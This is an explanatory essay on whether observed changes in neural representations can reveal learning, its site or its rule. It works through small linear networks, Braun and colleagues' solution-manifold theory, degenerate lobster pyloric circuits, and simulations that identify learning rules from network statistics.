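# Can changes in learned representations show how a network learned?

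## Representations, weights and learning rules

A neural network, whether made of living cells or simulated units, learns by changing the strengths of the connections between its units. This usually changes the units' activity too. Neuroscientists can measure both connection strengths and activity with electrodes and microscopes, and computer scientists can read them from a program. Researchers often use such measurements to draw conclusions about learning, for example that an animal has learned something, that the learning took place in a certain part of the brain, or that a certain procedure adjusted the connections.

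Changes in a network's representations may be weaker evidence of how it learned than they appear. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that in a simple class of networks, internal activity can change almost freely while the output stays the same. They warned that in both artificial and biological networks, an isolated change, whether a researcher observes it or induces it, "may not suffice to infer function, learning, or the underlying learning mechanisms".

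### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose an animal licks a spout twice when it sees a light and once when it hears a tone. A three-layer network can produce this behaviour. Its two input units represent the light and the tone, and each has the value 1 while its stimulus is on and 0 otherwise. Both connect to two hidden units, which are neither input nor output, and these connect to one output unit, whose value is the number of licks. Every connection has a *weight*, the number that multiplies the activity passing through it. The nearest counterpart in a brain is the strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Each hidden or output unit adds up its weighted inputs, so the network computes h = W₁x and y = W₂h, where x is the input activity, h the hidden activity, y the output, and W₁ and W₂ the matrices of weights.

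The hidden layer's *representation* of the light is the pattern of activity that the light produces there. The weights W₂ are the *readout*, which turns that pattern into an output. The *function* is the input-output map of the whole network, here two licks for the light and one for the tone. A *learning rule* determines how each weight changes with experience, and the *site of plasticity* is the set of connections that changed. *Downstream* means later on the path from input to output.

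| | Starting network | Rewired network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into hidden unit 1 (from light, from tone) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Weights into hidden unit 2 (from light, from tone) | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Readout weights (from hidden units 1 and 2) | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Hidden pattern for the light | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Hidden pattern for the tone | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
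| Licks for the light | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Licks for the tone | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An experimenter who records only the hidden layer might find the starting network on Monday and the rewired one on Friday. Hidden unit 2 used to respond to the tone alone and now responds to the light as well. A common summary of such data, the *representational similarity matrix*, is a table of how alike the activity patterns are for each pair of inputs. If similarity is measured by multiplying the two hidden patterns unit by unit and adding the products, the entry for light and tone rises from 0 to 1. The animal still licks as it always did, because one readout weight fell from 2 to 1 and cancelled the difference. But the experimenter did not record this *compensatory change*, so it looks as if the animal had learned to associate the light with the tone.

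The retrained network misleads the experimenter in the opposite way. The animal now licks three times for the tone, so it has learned something, but the hidden layer is exactly the same as on Monday. All the learning happened downstream, in a single readout weight. Braun and colleagues conclude from their analysis that both possibilities are problems for linking changes in representation to changes in function.

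### Families of learning rule

A learning rule changes the network's weights. If the starting network should give three licks for the tone but gives one, the error is 2.

*Gradient descent* moves every weight in the direction that most reduces the error. *Backpropagation*, the usual way to compute that direction, passes the error backwards from the output through each layer. With a step size of 0.1, the readout weight from hidden unit 2 rises by 0.2 (step size times error times the unit's activity). For a weight into the hidden layer, the product also includes the readout weight that follows it. The connection from the tone to hidden unit 2 rises by 0.2, and the connection from the tone to hidden unit 1, which has the larger readout weight, rises by 0.4. Backpropagation thus changes both layers, and hidden unit 1 begins to respond to a tone that did not activate it before.

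That extra factor makes neuroscientists uneasy. A synapse can change only through signals present at the synapse, a requirement that *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg and Savin, 2023) calls locality. The strength of another synapse further along is not obviously one of those signals. In an explainer, the Stanford AI Lab describes the difficulty as a wiring problem, because backpropagation needs backward connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, and there is little biological support for them. Several newer rules approximate backpropagation without mirrored connections.

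*Hebbian* rules don't have this problem. They strengthen a connection when the units at its two ends are active together, so the weight change is the step size times the activity before the synapse times the activity after it. In the starting network, the tone activates hidden unit 2 and the output, so the readout weight between them grows by 0.1. It grows whether or not one lick was the right answer, because the formula doesn't include the error. Without a constraint, such weights grow without limit. A classic fix, Oja's rule, subtracts a term that grows with the weight. The weights then settle on the first principal component of the input, the direction along which the inputs vary most.

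*Reward-modulated* rules add a third factor. In a minimal version from *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* (2024), the weight change is reward times the chosen action times the input activity. In a brain, the reward signal could be dopamine or another chemical that spreads widely. Because reward often comes late, many models add an eligibility trace, a temporary record at the synapse of which activity coincided. But every synapse receives the same reward signal, regardless of how much it contributed to the outcome. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of such schemes, lists the lack of credit assignment in deep networks as their main drawback. For REINFORCE, the standard algorithm of this type, Bredenberg and Savin note that performance falls rapidly as the network grows or the reward is delayed further.

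*Unsupervised* rules use only the inputs, without a target or a reward. Some, such as Oja's rule, compress the input. Others build a model that could generate the input, and still others pull the representations of related stimuli together and push those of unrelated stimuli apart.

These families overlap because "Hebbian" describes the form of the weight change and "unsupervised" describes the feedback available. Oja's rule is both. A Hebbian rule becomes supervised if a teacher forces the output unit to the correct value during learning. Engineers also routinely use backpropagation to train networks on unlabelled data. So evidence that a synapse follows a Hebbian rule doesn't show whether the circuit around it learns from a teacher.

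### Four questions put to one change

Researchers often have to use a single observed change to infer whether learning happened, where it happened, what rule it followed, and what the change is for.

In the Monday-to-Friday experiment, the answer to the first question is no, at least if learning means a change in function, because the rewired network gives the same output as the original for every input. Neuroscientists use the term *representational drift* for continuing change in a neural code while behaviour stays the same.

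Even a perfect recording of activity may not show where learning occurred. Hidden unit 2 began to respond to the light because a weight into the hidden layer changed. It would have responded the same way if no weight in the network had changed and something before the input layer, comparable to the eye or ear, had started to activate the tone's input unit whenever the light came on. Activity changes at the recorded site and at every other site the change reaches, but the plasticity may have occurred at none of them.

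Many different learning rules can reduce a network's error. Bredenberg and Savin show that a small weight change does so whenever it points within ninety degrees of the direction of steepest descent, so improved performance does little to identify the rule. Recordings of activity may not be enough either. In *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*, Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2024) simulated a small network learning by Oja's rule and kept the activity of its output neuron as data. They then trained a flexible rule against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the resulting activity from the data. The learned rule produced activity statistically indistinguishable from the original, even on held-out data. But its weights never converged to the first principal component, as they do under Oja's rule, and it strengthened and weakened synapses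 under quite different conditions. Measuring the weights would have revealed this difference, which the output neuron's activity did not show. The editors at *eLife* judged the evidence incomplete beyond the one rule studied. That is fair, but one clear case is enough to show that inferring a learning rule from activity can fail.

It may also be wrong to look for a single learning rule. Chou, Dudek and colleagues (2026) point out in *The diversity of the plasticitome* that decades of work centred on a few excitatory connections, and that evidence from other synapses and cell types is only now accumulating.

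The data help least with the last question, about purpose. Theorists usually state a purpose as an objective, a quantity that learning reduces or increases. Bredenberg and Savin show that any setting of the weights that minimises one objective also minimises infinitely many others, and that any update that reduces one objective also reduces infinitely many similar ones. In their view, choosing one of these objectives over the others reflects the theorist's preference.

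Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025), in *Memory by a thousand rules*, used automated search to find thousands of sets of plasticity rules for simulated spiking networks, selecting them only for keeping the network's activity stable. Simple memory, such as telling novel stimuli from old ones, emerged almost unavoidably. *Memory by accident*, a companion theory from the same year, explains that many weight settings stabilise a network equally well, and the one it reaches depends on its past inputs. A researcher who found that trace of past inputs in a brain would naturally say that the plasticity was there to store memories, although in these networks the rules were selected for stability.

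### When the data leave only one explanation

An explanation is *identifiable* when no other explanation fits the available data equally well. Identifiability depends on both the data and the explanation, and it can improve with more data. In the licking example, the outputs determine the product W₂W₁, which must turn a light into two licks and a tone into one, but they do not determine W₁ and W₂ separately. (The set of all weight settings that solve a task equally well is its *solution manifold*.) With a complete recording of the hidden layer as well, we could work out both sets of weights, but such recordings are rarely possible in brains.

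A well-known precedent in neuroscience comes from a circuit that was not learning. A few neurons in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of cells that drives stomach muscles, produce a steady three-part pattern of bursts called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the cells and synapses must be set to produce this rhythm. They built a model with three cells and seven synapses, chose each cell from five or six versions, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to the largest that makes a difference. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About 20% produced bursts in roughly the right order. A stricter test compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if fifteen features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within the range of the real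 animals. In total, 452,516 circuits (2.2%) passed.

Those circuits had little else in common. Two of them produced nearly identical rhythms even though every conductance compared (a measure of how readily current flows through a channel or synapse) differed at least threefold. When Prinz and colleagues narrowed the target further, to circuits within 10% of a chosen rhythm on all fifteen features, most synaptic conductances still covered their full range.

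However, the circuits' output carried information about some parameters, but far fewer than one would guess. The synapse from the LP cell to the PY cell exceeded a low strength in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real lobsters too. The speed of the rhythm also narrowed down which version of the pacemaker cell a circuit contained. Sometimes the data fix a relation between parameters but not their values. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* (2025) describes two automated searches that started from the same point and arrived at different plasticity rules for one recognition task, yet in both the parameters traded off against each other in a similar way.

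A database of models shows what is possible, but real lobsters might still build their circuits within narrow limits. Nowotny and Rabinovich raised this objection in *Models Wagging the Dog* and questioned whether such databases can settle the matter at all. Evidence from animals seems mostly to support Prinz and colleagues. According to the 2023 review *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, recordings confirmed that lobsters and their relatives share the rhythm but differ in the underlying structure. Newer modeling also supports them. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) found that seven of fifteen parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range in a set of pyloric circuits evolved to have closely similar timing.

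### Observing a change and inducing one

The experiments so far relied on observation alone. An obvious way to address this limitation is to intervene, for example by strengthening a synapse or silencing a cell, and see what the animal does. A change the researcher makes in this way is *induced*, as opposed to an *observed* change, which experience produced and a researcher measured.

Intervention can distinguish between explanations that fit the same observations. The starting and rewired networks were indistinguishable from behaviour, but when hidden unit 2 is silenced, the light still produces two licks in the starting network and only one in the rewired network. Perturbations can also reveal differences between real circuits. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (2020) describes how pyloric circuits with the same normal rhythm break down in different ways at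 extreme temperatures. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) notes that injecting current into a network of oscillating cells can shift their timing and so reveal the weights between them.

Compensation is also the main problem when experimenters induce changes. If an experimenter strengthens the connection from the light to hidden unit 2 in the starting network and leaves the readout alone, the animal licks three times for the light instead of twice. But if the experimenter tests the animal a week later, the readout may have adjusted to 1 and 1, which would return licking to normal and make the connection seem unrelated to it. Prinz and colleagues predicted that some mutations may likewise show little effect because other parts of the circuit adjust. Some circuits also tolerate a change without any adjustment. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit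 function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that their model of the pyloric circuit withstood altered synapses better than altered properties of the cells themselves, so changing a synapse can have little effect on the rhythm even when that synapse takes part in it.

The induced third lick shows that the connection can alter behaviour, but not that the animal's own learning changed that connection. The retrained network also gained licks, for the tone, without any change to the weights into its hidden layer. To find out which connections the animal did use, the experimenter has to measure them while it learns, or block their plasticity and see whether it still learns.

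## A linear network whose hidden layer can change while its output stays the same

In the licking network, one readout weight fell from 2 to 1, which exactly cancelled a change in the hidden layer. Every linear network with a hidden layer allows infinitely many such cancellations. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every weight setting that solves a given task in a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, which they call a two-layer network. The formulas hold for any training data, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers.

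### Changes that cancel

The network computes y = W₂W₁x, with hidden activity h = W₁x. An invertible matrix Q mixes the hidden units' activities in a way that a second matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any such Q, the output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x. Q⁻¹Q is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, so the output is still W₂W₁x for every input, but the hidden activity changes from h to Qh.

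For example, suppose the animal has a second response, so that the light now calls for two licks and the tone for one lever press. In the starting network, each hidden unit copies one input, so W₁ is the identity matrix, and W₂ is the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1). Let Q have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that hidden unit 1 responds to the tone as well as the light. The inverse of Q has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1).

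| | Starting network | Transformed network | Minimum-norm network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (√2, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Rows of W₂ | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, −2) and (0, 1) | (√2, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Rows of the product W₂W₁ | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Rows of the similarity matrix | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 2) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
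| Sum of all squared weights | 7 | 12 | 6 |

In the transformed network, the tone activates both hidden units. Hidden unit 1 alone would make the animal lick twice for the tone, but a new inhibitory connection from hidden unit 2, with a weight of −2, cancels those licks. The animal behaves exactly as before, but the similarity of light and tone has risen from 0 to 1, and the tone's similarity to itself has risen from 1 to 2.

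Suppose an experimenter fitted a decoder to the starting network and found diag(2, 1). Applied to the transformed hidden layer, this decoder still gives two licks for the light, but for the tone it wrongly adds two licks to the lever press. The animal doesn't make this mistake, because its own readout changed together with its hidden layer.

If H is the matrix of hidden patterns, with one column per stimulus, the similarity matrix is HᵀH, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The transformation turns it into HᵀQᵀQH. When Q is a rotation or a reflection, QᵀQ is the identity, so the similarity matrix stays the same. An old decoder can still fail completely. For example, swapping the two hidden units of the starting network changes no similarities, but the old decoder would give one lever press for the light and two licks for the tone.

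So a representation can change without any change in function, because the next layer compensates. (The sentences that open the paper's discussion of neural data seem to swap "function" and "representation" in this case. The mathematics leaves no doubt about which way round it goes.)

### Four classes of solution

Transformations by Q reach the whole solution manifold only when the network has as many inputs as outputs and the task uses all of them. Other tasks leave more freedom. Suppose a hum played in some of the animal's training trials and required no response, and a certain smell never occurred in training. A network that solves the task must give no output for the hum, but its hidden layer may respond to the hum as long as the readout cancels that response. The training data don't constrain how the network responds to the smell.

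Braun and colleagues divide the manifold into classes according to what the weights minimise besides the error. The "size" of a matrix here means the sum of its squared entries.

| Class | What the weights minimise besides error | Hidden response to the hum | Response to the smell | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Allowed | Any hidden response, any output | Almost free |
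| Least-squares | Size of the whole map W₂W₁ | Allowed | Any hidden response that the readout can cancel, no output | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activity on the training data plus size of W₂ | None | Any hidden response, any output | One only |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | None | None | One only |

General and least-squares solutions have *task-agnostic* representations, whose similarity matrix depends on which of the many possible input weights the network has. The two minimum-norm classes have *task-specific* representations, whose similarity matrix the training data fully determine. Even in these classes, the training data don't determine the activity of single units, because any rotation of the hidden layer works equally well.

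The minimum-norm network in the table of weights shows how minimizing a norm removes the freedom to change the weights without changing the output. The path from light to licks needs two weights whose product is 2. The starting network uses 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 5. Using √2 for both gives 4, the smallest possible sum. A smaller input weight would need a larger readout weight, which would increase the sum.

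However, the two minimum-norm classes can have different similarity matrices. When the inputs are linearly independent, the minimum representation-norm matrix is the matrix square root of YᵀY, where YᵀY is the table of similarities between the target outputs, so it depends only on the targets. The minimum weight-norm matrix also depends on the inputs. In the example so far, the two matrices are the same. If a brighter light drives its input unit to 2 instead of 1, and the animal should still lick twice, the minimum representation-norm matrix stays at diag(2, 1) while the minimum weight-norm matrix becomes diag(4, 1). Both networks still behave identically, and both have "task-specific" representations.

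### An elephant and a random walk

Braun and colleagues used a semantic task to illustrate how freely hidden activity can vary in the task-agnostic classes. The network learns to place sixteen items in a hierarchy. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal or an object. Each item enters as a random vector, and 31 outputs encode its place in the hierarchy. They found a least-squares solution in which the table of hidden activity, with one row per unit and one column per item, forms a picture of an elephant. The network still classifies every item correctly, but the ample structure in its similarity matrix comes from the elephant, not the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, the hidden activity looks like noise, but the similarity matrix shows the hierarchy clearly. The minimum weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with accidental similarities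 among the random input vectors.

They also moved networks randomly along the manifold. At each step of a random walk through the least-squares class, they changed both weight matrices slightly at random, then used gradient descent and the class's constraints to return the network to a solution. In the minimum-norm classes, they varied only what the formulas leave free. The task was small, with six inputs, sixteen hidden units, two outputs and four training patterns. They then applied three standard methods of neural data analysis to the resulting networks.

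One method tests how well a linear fit predicts the hidden activity of one network from that of another. Researchers often read a good fit as a sign that two systems process information in similar ways. In the simulations, fits between networks with the same function were only slightly better on average than fits between networks with different functions. The class of solution mattered much more. Least-squares networks best predicted networks with other functions, and minimum weight-norm networks predicted them worst. Among networks with the same function, the worst fits came from predicting a task-agnostic hidden layer from a task-specific one. This is because a task-agnostic layer can keep all four training patterns separate, whereas a minimum-norm layer keeps only the two dimensions that the outputs need, and a linear fit cannot recover the missing dimensions. With only four patterns,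 a layer that keeps them all separate can fit almost anything, so the toy task probably exaggerates the scores. However, the asymmetry between layers with more and fewer dimensions does not depend on the small number of patterns.

Representational similarity analysis correlates the similarity matrices of two systems. For task-agnostic networks, the correlation rose and fell unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the two networks had the same function. In a shorter version of the paper, Braun and colleagues add that comparisons between networks with different functions were statistically significant at some points and not at others. A researcher who recorded at the right moment could therefore publish a significant similarity between two networks that do different things. For task-specific networks, the correlation stayed constant, but it was not perfect between a minimum weight-norm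 network and a minimum representation-norm network with the same function.

Finally, they trained a linear decoder on the hidden layer at the start of the walk and then froze it. The decoder's error grew rapidly, even though the network's own error did not. Neuroscientists have also seen decoders fail over time in animals, and this result means that such a failure can occur without a change in function.

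### Why noisy weights favour one similarity matrix

Representations in brains and artificial networks so often reflect the task, which is puzzling if many different hidden-layer representations can produce the same output. Braun and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage that only task-specific solutions have.

Good generalisation does not require a particular hidden-layer representation. Selecting the solutions to one task that make the smallest error on a second dataset constrains only the product W₂W₁, which a transformation by Q does not change. The network that generalises best can therefore have an elephant-shaped representation in its hidden layer, and an experimenter who records that layer learns nothing about how well the network generalises.

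For the same reason, robustness to noisy inputs doesn't distinguish the three networks in the table of weights. Random noise added to the input passes through the whole map, so the extra error it causes is proportional to the size of W₂W₁, which is 5 for all three. Input noise favours least-squares solutions over other general solutions, because they give no output for input directions that never occurred in training. But least-squares solutions have task-agnostic representations.

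Noise in the weights themselves is different. Add a random matrix E₁ to W₁ and another, E₂, to W₂. The output is then

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂E₁x + E₂W₁x + E₂E₁x.

The term W₂E₁x is noise from the input weights after it passes through the readout, so it grows with the readout weights. The term E₂W₁x is noise from the readout weights multiplied by the hidden activity, so it grows with that activity. The last term does not depend on W₁ or W₂. If the noise is independent and averages to zero, the cross terms vanish from the average squared error. With suitably scaled noise, the part of the expected error that depends on the weights is proportional to the size of the hidden activity plus the size of W₂. Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, and they all share one similarity matrix. Robustness to weight noise therefore requires a task-specific representation, because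 with noise the error depends on the two layers separately and not only on their product.

In the worked example, the sums of squared weights also determine this error. They are 7 for the starting network, 12 for the transformed one and 6 for the minimum. The transformed network has twice the avoidable error of the best network. But the starting network is only a sixth above the minimum, and its similarity matrix, the identity, still differs from the optimal diag(2, 1). The theorem describes the exact optimum, but a brain under moderate pressure to resist noise could stop short of it. The theorem also assumes that noise has the same variance at every weight in a layer. If strong synapses fluctuated more than weak ones, the best solution could be different.

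Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure for robust weights may help explain why separate systems arrive at similar representations. They call this an inductive bias (a tendency to favour some solutions over others) rather than a general principle. They think no one should assume, without specific justification, that similar functions come with similar representations.

### Networks that are not linear

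Real neurons and most artificial networks are nonlinear, and no one has fully described the solution manifold for nonlinear networks in general. Braun and colleagues therefore ran simulations, training networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The hidden units were ReLUs, which output their summed input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Networks that started with small weights developed a task-specific similarity matrix, in which images of the same digit had similar representations.

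They then reshaped the hidden activity for 1,024 of the images until it formed a picture of two elephants, with the constraint that the network must give every training image the same label as before. This shows freedom in the labels only, because the exact outputs could still shift. A stricter test used changes that preserve the outputs exactly:

- multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number;
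- adding "nuisance" units that respond to the images but have outgoing weights of zero;
- duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
- changing input weights in directions that never occur in the training images.

Such changes were enough to make the similarity matrix task-agnostic. The results with noise also resembled the linear theory. Across networks from eight random starting points, input noise harmed only those with altered weights in the unused input directions. Weight noise harmed the rescaled, nuisance and duplicated versions more than the original, but it harmed the duplicated version less than the other two because the copies' noise partly averages out. In the nuisance version, noise turns a nuisance unit's outgoing weights of zero into small random numbers, so its irrelevant activity reaches the output. Without noise, none of the changes raised the error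 on new test images.

Three of the same researchers have since worked out much of the theory for nonlinear networks. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating and rescaling features. The researchers define a network's similarity score as the correlation between its similarity matrix and a fixed reference, which could come from a brain scan. For ReLU and related units, each added hidden unit widens the range of scores available to networks with exactly the same function, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. When the input has at least about as many dimensions as there are stimuli, as with images, the widest range generally runs from almost −1 to almost 1. By their formula, a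 comparison based on 100 images would need at most 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum to reach those limits.

Theiss and colleagues argue that harder tasks need not leave fewer solutions if networks grow along with their tasks, as they do in practice. This challenges a popular argument that networks trained on broad enough tasks must converge on the same representation because harder tasks have fewer solutions. The researchers don't claim to have found every change that preserves a network's function, so representations may be able to vary even more than their results show. However, the scores at the ends of the range are possible but not typical. As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights can also restore a unique similarity matrix, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the function. All six of the small networks they analysed for a simple logic task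 meet the conditions under which this holds.

### The warning and the stability-plasticity dilemma

Braun and colleagues' warning about isolated changes comes from their discussion of the *stability-plasticity dilemma*, in which a network must change its connections to learn something new, but the changes may overwrite what it already knows. Some algorithms for continual learning therefore limit changes to weights that matter for old tasks. Braun and colleagues argue that the dilemma need not apply to a network as a whole. In every class of solution, many configurations of synapses and representations implement the same function, so a synapse can change without any loss of memory if other synapses change with it. Whether a synapse has changed is therefore weak evidence of whether the network has learned or forgotten anything.

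The argument works for weights but only partly for functions. Their formula for a second task shows that a network that keeps its first task intact can change its output only along input directions that the first task never used. The animal can learn any response to the new smell without losing its response to the light. But a linear network that gives two licks for the light and one press for the tone must give two licks and one press when both come on together. It cannot learn a different response to the pair without changing its response to the light or the tone alone.

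The changes must also be coordinated. In the least-squares random walks, random movement alone would have ruined performance, and gradient descent used the error to restore it after each step. A brain drifting along its solution manifold would need a similar way to correct errors, unless its synaptic changes happened to cancel out.

The word "isolated" matters in the warning because an experimenter who measured both W₁ and W₂ in the worked example would immediately see that the change in one compensates for the change in the other.

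### Which solutions learning reaches

Braun and colleagues' theorems describe end states and explicitly assume no learning algorithm. This makes the result very general but leaves open how often learning produces the awkward cases. As with the database of pyloric circuits, a solution can exist even if no real system ever reaches it.

For some kinds of training, mathematics can show whether learning could have changed the hidden layer in this way. Gradient flow is gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that gradient flow keeps certain differences between neighbouring layers constant in deep linear networks. So for each hidden unit, the sum of squared outgoing weights minus the sum of squared incoming weights never changes. These differences are 3 and 0 for the two hidden units in the starting network,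 and 2 and 4 in the transformed network. Gradient flow could therefore never turn one network into the other, whatever sequence of tasks it learned. If an experimenter knew that an animal learned by gradient flow, they could conclude that something else caused the change in similarity from 0 to 1.

The same law explains why the size of the initial weights matters. If all the weights start close to zero, the differences also start close to zero and stay there, which leaves the two layers balanced, as they are in a minimum weight-norm solution. *When Representations Align* (2024) reports a matching pattern in theory and in small simulations. Small initial weights lead to structured representations, whereas in another regime the result depends on the inputs and the random starting weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives the exact course of learning in two-layer linear networks as a function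 of their initial weights.

Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation or weight decay. *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (Lindsey and Menon, 2025) proves that the balanced solutions are the ones that minimise this penalty. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient flow keeps a minimum-norm network at minimum norm, and that regularisation pushes other networks towards minimum norm exponentially fast. Under these conditions, a network cannot end up on most of the solution manifold in the long run.

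Training can also lead to solutions that do not have low norm. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time and takes steps of finite size. Ziyin and Chuang analysed deep linear networks using a standard approximation to this method, which adds a small penalty on the gradients of single examples. Almost all solutions to the task have representations that differ from one another, but those that minimise this penalty share the same representation up to rotation and scale. This holds for networks of different widths and depths, and even when each network receives a differently transformed version of the inputs. Weight decay breaks the agreement because it balances the sizes of the weights rather than those of the gradients. Two laboratories that train networks on the same task with different methods could therefore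 each find a reproducible similarity matrix that differs from the other's.

The proof requires the network's remaining errors to be independent of the input, which is unusual in practice. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) provides some experimental support. It reports that two six-layer networks, trained separately on randomly transformed MNIST images, ended up with matching representations in every pair of layers. Representations in large models align far less. Ziyin and Chuang cite a typical alignment score of about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect.

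Work on recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, suggests that training narrows the range of solutions but still leaves more than one. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks and found that networks that perform equally well can differ dramatically inside. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises each new network when earlier networks' activity can linearly predict its own. On classic neuroscience tasks, the method found solutions whose representations and dynamics differ from those that ordinary training usually produces. A survey of normally trained networks would therefore underestimate how many explanations fit the behaviour.

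A change in similarity is more informative when we know the class of solution. If two minimum weight-norm networks receive the same inputs and have different similarity matrices, they must compute different functions. But networks that compute different functions can still have the same similarity matrix. For example, if the animal learns to press twice for the light and lick once for the tone, the minimum-norm similarity matrix is still diag(2, 1), although both responses have changed.

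In *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?*, a keynote at a computational neuroscience conference, Grant, Braun and colleagues (2026) proposed studying the variety itself. They use "representational plurality" to mean different representations that support identical behaviour but differ in what they let the network do next, such as transferring what it has learned. Their suggested tests include withholding some of the training data and measuring behaviour afterwards. Like the smell, withheld inputs can distinguish solutions that agree only on the training data, but they cannot distinguish the starting network from the transformed one, because those two agree on every possible input.

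Further learning can make the two networks respond differently. Suppose a trainer now wants one lick for the tone in addition to the lever press, and both networks take one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. In the starting network, light and tone have a similarity of 0, and the response to the light stays at two licks. In the transformed network, they have a similarity of 1, and the response to the light rises to 2.1 licks, although the light was off during this training.

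## Simulated networks in which the learning rule is known

One step of gradient descent was enough to distinguish the starting network from the transformed one, although the two had given the same output for every input. An experimenter who records a network throughout learning has many such steps to analyze. But nobody knows the true learning rule in an animal, so the experimenter's conclusions can't be checked. Researchers who simulate a network choose the rule themselves and can see whether a method of analysis recovers it.

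### Telling four rules apart

In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four learning rules, and tried to identify each network's rule from simple statistics of its weights and activity.

Two of the rules are standard versions of gradient descent with backpropagation. *Stochastic gradient descent with momentum* adds part of the previous weight change to each new one, and *Adam* also adjusts the step size separately for every weight. The other two rules don't need backward connections that mirror the forward ones. In *feedback alignment*, errors travel backwards through fixed random weights. The forward weights gradually come to partly resemble these random weights, which makes the errors useful. *Information alignment*, from *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*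 (Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues, 2020), lets the backward weights learn too. A Hebbian term strengthens them, and two other terms keep them and their signals small. Nayebi and colleagues left out purely Hebbian learning because deep networks easily fail to train with it.

Nayebi and colleagues varied the task and the architecture so that the results would not depend on either. Some networks sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, some learned from the same photographs without labels, some recognised spoken words against background noise, and some sorted small images into ten categories. The ten architectures ranged from four or five layers to 34. Each network went through its training data 100 times, and the researchers took a snapshot at the start and after every fifth pass, 21 in all.

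Nayebi and colleagues took three kinds of measurement from each layer: the weights, the units' activity, and the amount by which the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. The third resembles an experiment that stimulates some neurons and records from their targets. The classifiers received only summary statistics of these measurements, such as the mean, variance and median. Nayebi and colleagues removed every statistic that grew without limit in some network, which left 24. Each was computed at 21 snapshots, so the data for each layer consisted of 504 numbers and a label for whether the layer was early, middle or deep.

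Given all of these statistics, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) almost always identified the learning rule correctly, whereas guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Each of the three kinds of measurement also worked about equally well alone. A linear classifier did worse, especially with activity statistics. The classifiers confused momentum with Adam more often than they confused the two alignment rules with each other, which makes sense because momentum and Adam follow the same gradient with different step sizes.

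The classifiers easily separated momentum from information alignment in networks that had the same step size and had reached similar accuracy on the photographs, so neither step size nor accuracy can explain that result. This comparison matters because feedback alignment performs poorly on hard tasks, so the statistics might otherwise reflect only how well a network had learned. Each layer also counted as a separate example, so layers from one network could appear in both the training and the test data. Nayebi and colleagues therefore withheld all the networks of one architecture at a time, and the random forest did only slightly worse on them. It generalised less well to new tasks, especially from labelled to unlabelled learning and from deep networks on large tasks to shallow networks on the small one.

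The timing of the snapshots mattered more than their number. Classifiers identified the rule about as well from a few snapshots 25 passes apart as from many snapshots five passes apart. A classifier trained on snapshots from only one third of the network's training period did worse on the other two thirds. An experimenter with a limited number of recording days should therefore probably spread them over the whole learning period.

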